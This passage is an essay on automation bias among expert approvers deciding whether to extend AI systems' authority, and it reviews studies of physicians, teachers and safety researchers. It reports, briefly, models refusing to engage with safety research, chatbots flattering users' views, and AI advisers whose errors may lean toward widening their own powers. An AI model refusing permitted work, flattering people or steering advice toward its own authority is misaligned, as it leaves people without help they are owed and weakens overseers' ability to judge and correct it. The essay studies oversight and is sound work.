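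Approving wider AI authority also requires different expertise. A senior radiologist on the hospital committee knows how to read a mammogram, but the committee has to judge how often the AI will fail, on which patients, and whether anyone will notice. The physicians who treated the invented Lyndsay syndrome, where their medical knowledge didn't apply, made the same kinds of mistakes as the public. A radiologist can likewise be close to a novice at deciding whether to let an AI clear mammograms. Knowledge of AI might fill that gap.

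### Does AI knowledge protect people?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later did. They scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions about AI made up a fifth of the score, familiarity with AI (for example, from the news or friends) made up two fifths, and experience of programming or using AI applications made up the other two fifths.

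The table shows how often people switched their answer after seeing the AI's advice, as estimated by a statistical model.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

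The evidence for the last part is thin. The researchers counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Few people had high scores, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly. The estimate for the highest combined score also goes beyond the data. It comes from this curve:

log odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

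Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The curve falls to 16% only at a score of 1.

An official who has read a lot about AI and uses it regularly may well be near the peak. People who build AI systems would be near the top of the scale, where the survey has little data. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often, but they had also learned the task better.

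*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

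About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received AI advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference in the other three cases would have been about 28 points.

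Some of the 28-point gap may reflect a lack of helpful advice rather than harm from faulty advice, because the comparison group received correct advice on the same cases. The researchers did not assign a group to work without advice, so the trial cannot separate the two. It also had no untrained physicians, so the effect of the training is unknown. The training may have halved the influence of the errors or had no effect on it. But it did not bring the physicians with faulty advice up to the level of those with correct advice, even with more than 12 minutes for each case.

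Knowing more about AI may also make people worse at judging their own performance. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but less accurate in judging it. People who know when they are unsure can use advice well even without spotting its errors, but an approver who overrates their own understanding loses that advantage.

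### Teachers who checked visibly wrong marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked experts to check work in their own field, with errors that were easy to find. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers, who had about 20 years' experience on average, a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

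In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own marks.

| Version | Average distance from fair mark, human label | Average distance from fair mark, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

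After adjustment for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the error in the harsh version by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. It made no significant difference in the lenient version.

The wrong mark itself may have mattered more than the AI label. The suggested mark was three points from the fair one. In the harsh version, teachers ended up 46% of that distance from the fair mark when they thought a colleague had made the suggestion, and 53% when they thought an AI had. Most of the error would therefore have occurred even with a human adviser. However, we can't tell how much of it was anchoring, because no group marked the work without seeing a suggestion. Some teachers may dislike giving a student 2 out of 10, whatever anyone suggests.

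The AI label had its clearest effects on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers, and those who rated their own technological skills highly. In these groups, it increased the error by 0.44 to 0.53 points. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about some of these comparisons because the estimates for different groups overlap. But an organisation would probably choose well-qualified staff who are comfortable with technology to assess an AI system, and this experiment gives no reason to expect them to be less deferential.

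It is unclear why teachers kept more of the harsh marks under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict AI as competent and accountable. Yet teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, so a belief in its superior ability does not easily explain the result. Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may partly have been justifying what they had already done.

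At the end of the study, the researchers asked teachers about letting AI grade, which is close to the question an approver faces. On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers' average willingness was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3. As a group, they leaned against giving AI this authority, but they had deferred more to its harsh marks than to a colleague's. An approver's stated caution about AI is therefore weak evidence that AI advice has not influenced them.

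If harshness does make a source seem more competent, an AI-written review that criticises a system's minor faults at length before recommending approval might seem more rigorous than one that only praises it. The experiment did not test this, and a mark out of ten is much simpler than a safety review.

### Following advice that fits existing beliefs

Approvers may also accept AI advice mainly when it agrees with what they already think. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in the second of their studies of predictions about teachers. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

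The third study, with civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to detect childcare benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to this kind of bias. If so, professionals can learn to resist it, although that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

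Selective reliance would be easy to miss in a committee. Suppose members who favour wider AI authority become more confident after reading a favourable analysis, while the sceptics dismiss it. The committee's average view may hardly change, even though the analysis has increased the disagreement among its members.

A chatbot can add to the problem by agreeing with the person who consults it. Requarth describes a 2026 study in which 11 leading AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants placed more trust in the more flattering responses and often called the models that gave them objective or fair. An approver who asks a chatbot whether a planned expansion seems reasonable may get their own opinion back with better arguments. This would make the approver harder to correct, although it would not be anchoring on the AI's view.

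### How approvals differ from the experiments

| Feature | Most of the experiments | Approving wider authority |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Several similar cases in a row | Few decisions, each somewhat different |
| Feedback | The researchers know the answer and sometimes show it | Consequences may take months or years to appear |
| Right answer | A test result or an expert panel provides it | Reasonable experts may disagree |
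| Form of advice | A category, score or dose | Often a long written argument |
| Adviser's position | Nothing in the advice affects the adviser | The advice concerns the adviser's own powers, or those of similar systems |

Decisions to widen an AI system's authority are rare, and the specialists who make them seldom get the predictable tasks and prompt feedback that build skill. A committee that refuses to extend a system's authority never learns what would have happened if it had agreed, just as a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

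Even careful observation reveals little about rare failures. If a system has made no serious error in a series of independent cases, statisticians can put a rough upper limit on its error rate with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of cases without an error

A reviewer who has watched the system handle 300 cases without an error can rule out only error rates above about 1%. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases, the reviewer would need to see 300,000 cases without an error. No individual sees that many, so the reviewer has to rely on outside analysis, which may come from an AI.

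A system's good record can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which participants made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Organisations usually consider giving a system more authority because it has performed well, so its reviewers may have the kind of experience that discourages checking.

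Many approvals depend on AI safety research, a subject on which specialists often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written research proposals. When two researchers both had a preference between two proposals, they chose the same one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

That does not mean each researcher was guessing. If one proposal in each pair is truly better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p, then

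agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If researchers agree 53% of the time, each would choose the better proposal about 62% of the time. Their accuracy would be lower if they shared some of the same mistakes.

A specialist who is right 62% of the time should be open to advice but has little basis for recognising when it is bad. The neuroradiologists who resisted false marks on brain scans were much better able to do so because they were already accurate without help. If experts are protected mainly by the precision of their own judgement, safety reviewers will have much less protection on questions like these.

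The AI's advice may also be weak. To test AI models, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were more likely to agree. They estimated that a researcher would match the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

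The low agreement may have causes other than the difficulty of the subject. The same AI system wrote all the proposals and then selected the better ones, so the proposals in many pairs may have been about equally good. Some of the researchers also judged proposals outside their own specialty. Approvers face easier questions in some fields. For example, a committee considering automated mammogram reading can follow patients to learn who had cancer, although it must still decide how many missed cancers would be acceptable.

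When an AI's recommendation is a written argument rather than a number, an approver can reject it and still adopt its list of risks, its comparisons or its view of what the decision is about. Requarth argues that experts may notice a wrong suggestion without noticing that their sense of the problem has changed. Weight of advice can't measure this because it applies only to numerical estimates.

In another 2026 experiment that Requarth describes, people wrote essays on controversial topics, such as the death penalty, with an AI that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards made a difference. These people were not specialists, however, and Requarth notes that nobody has yet tracked whether scientists who use AI in their own field undergo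 unnoticed changes in their thinking. Scientists might be more resistant.

Written arguments can also take longer to check than a mark on a scan. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* raises the prospect of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. A reviewer of that code could judge only a summary, possibly also written by a model, and careful reading would not reveal what the summary left out.

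In most experiments with wrong advice, the researchers planted the errors or the AI misread a case. When an AI system advises on its own authority, its errors could lean more consistently in one direction. Even without seeking power, it might favour wider authority because it learned from its developer's optimistic documents. Errors that always favour wider authority would not cancel out over many decisions the way random errors tend to.

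*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, provides some evidence on whether models behave differently when their work concerns AI safety. The researchers tested four leading models for the UK government's AI Security Institute, looking for sabotage of safety research by models that worked as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with the research. Newer models have since replaced these, and sabotaging code is a different problem from giving biased advice about a system's powers.

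Anchoring could also build up over repeated approvals. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to £1,000 without permission. At each review, an AI-written report proposes doubling the limit. The approver would leave it unchanged without the report, but gives the proposal a weight of 0.3:

limit after n reviews = £1,000 × 1.3ⁿ

The limit is about £3,700 after five reviews and £10,600 after nine. The approver never accepts a proposal in full, but the limit rises more than tenfold because each compromise becomes the starting point for the next review. Most experiments cannot show this because their cases don't build on earlier decisions.

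Approvers at least know that an adviser may have an interest in the outcome. People often discount interested advice, but they may not discount it enough. Auditors, for example, know that managers may want a favourable figure. Yet in the loan-loss experiment by Commerford and colleagues, auditors who had AI evidence against the managers' market-based estimate still gave the managers' figure a weight of about 0.6.

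### Reasons to expect approvers to do better

Approvers have a large advantage over a radiologist reading a single scan, because they can compare the AI's results on thousands of past cases with the actual outcomes rather than having to spot an error on one patient. They can also have an independent statistician check the analysis. And they can grant authority in stages, for example by letting the AI clear only the lowest-risk mammograms for three months while radiologists re-read a random sample. An approver who has anchored on an optimistic forecast can then correct the mistake before it affects many people. Staging works best when failures are frequent enough to show up in the sample and easy to reverse.

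Professionals also sometimes override recommendations that are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study conducted outside the laboratory, found that staff at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the score on their screen was wrong. The staff had other information about the family, as an approver may have information about a system besides the AI's analysis.

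Having more time should also help, because research cited in the same paper suggests that time pressure increases over-reliance on decision aids. An approver may have weeks to decide, whereas the cadets had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft. But that research also links over-reliance to complex tasks, and predicting how a system will behave with new powers is very complex. Even with an easy task and the correct answers marked, many of the Greek teachers did not fully correct the grade.

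Important approvals usually involve several people, who can correct one another. In the *TASTE* study, researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared these researchers' preferences with those of two researchers from a separate discussion.

| Confidence in their scores | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
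| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. It appeared to raise agreement only when researchers were strongly confident, and that nine-point rise could be due to chance, since each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons. If the rise is real, a committee might benefit from asking members how confident they are after discussion and giving more weight to the more confident ones.

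In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can easily correct either problem. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. More discussion may clarify those disagreements without settling them.

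A committee also gives less protection if all its members read the same AI analysis. Suppose reviewers estimate a system's risk on a 100-point scale, and each is typically off by 20 points, independently of the others. The AI analysis is off by 30, and each reviewer gives it a weight of 0.4. The typical error of the average of n reviewers is then

typical error = √[(0.6 × 20)² / n + (0.4 × 30)²]

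| Number of reviewers | Typical error without the analysis | Typical error with the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 13.1 |

Although the analysis is badly wrong, a lone reviewer does slightly better with it because it offsets some of the reviewer's own error. Five reviewers do worse with it because averaging their views partly cancels out their individual errors but not the error they all took from the AI, and adding more members would not remove that error. The committee gets the full benefit of its size only if at least some members form a view without the analysis.

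Accountability could make approvers more careful, as it did with the students in the simulated flight task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes this effect as especially relevant to experts who are publicly visible or elected. An official who signs an approval may have to defend it at an inquiry, whereas participants in most experiments never have to explain a wrong answer.

But the effect of accountability depends on which mistakes attract blame. An official, like a bail judge, may be blamed more for a visible disaster than for an overcautious refusal, which gives them a reason to refuse even when the evidence for approval is good. At a company whose competitors are moving faster, the harm from delay may be more visible than the risks, which would give the same person a reason to approve. In both cases, accountability could make an approver rely less on the AI's analysis without making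 them better at judging whether it is right.
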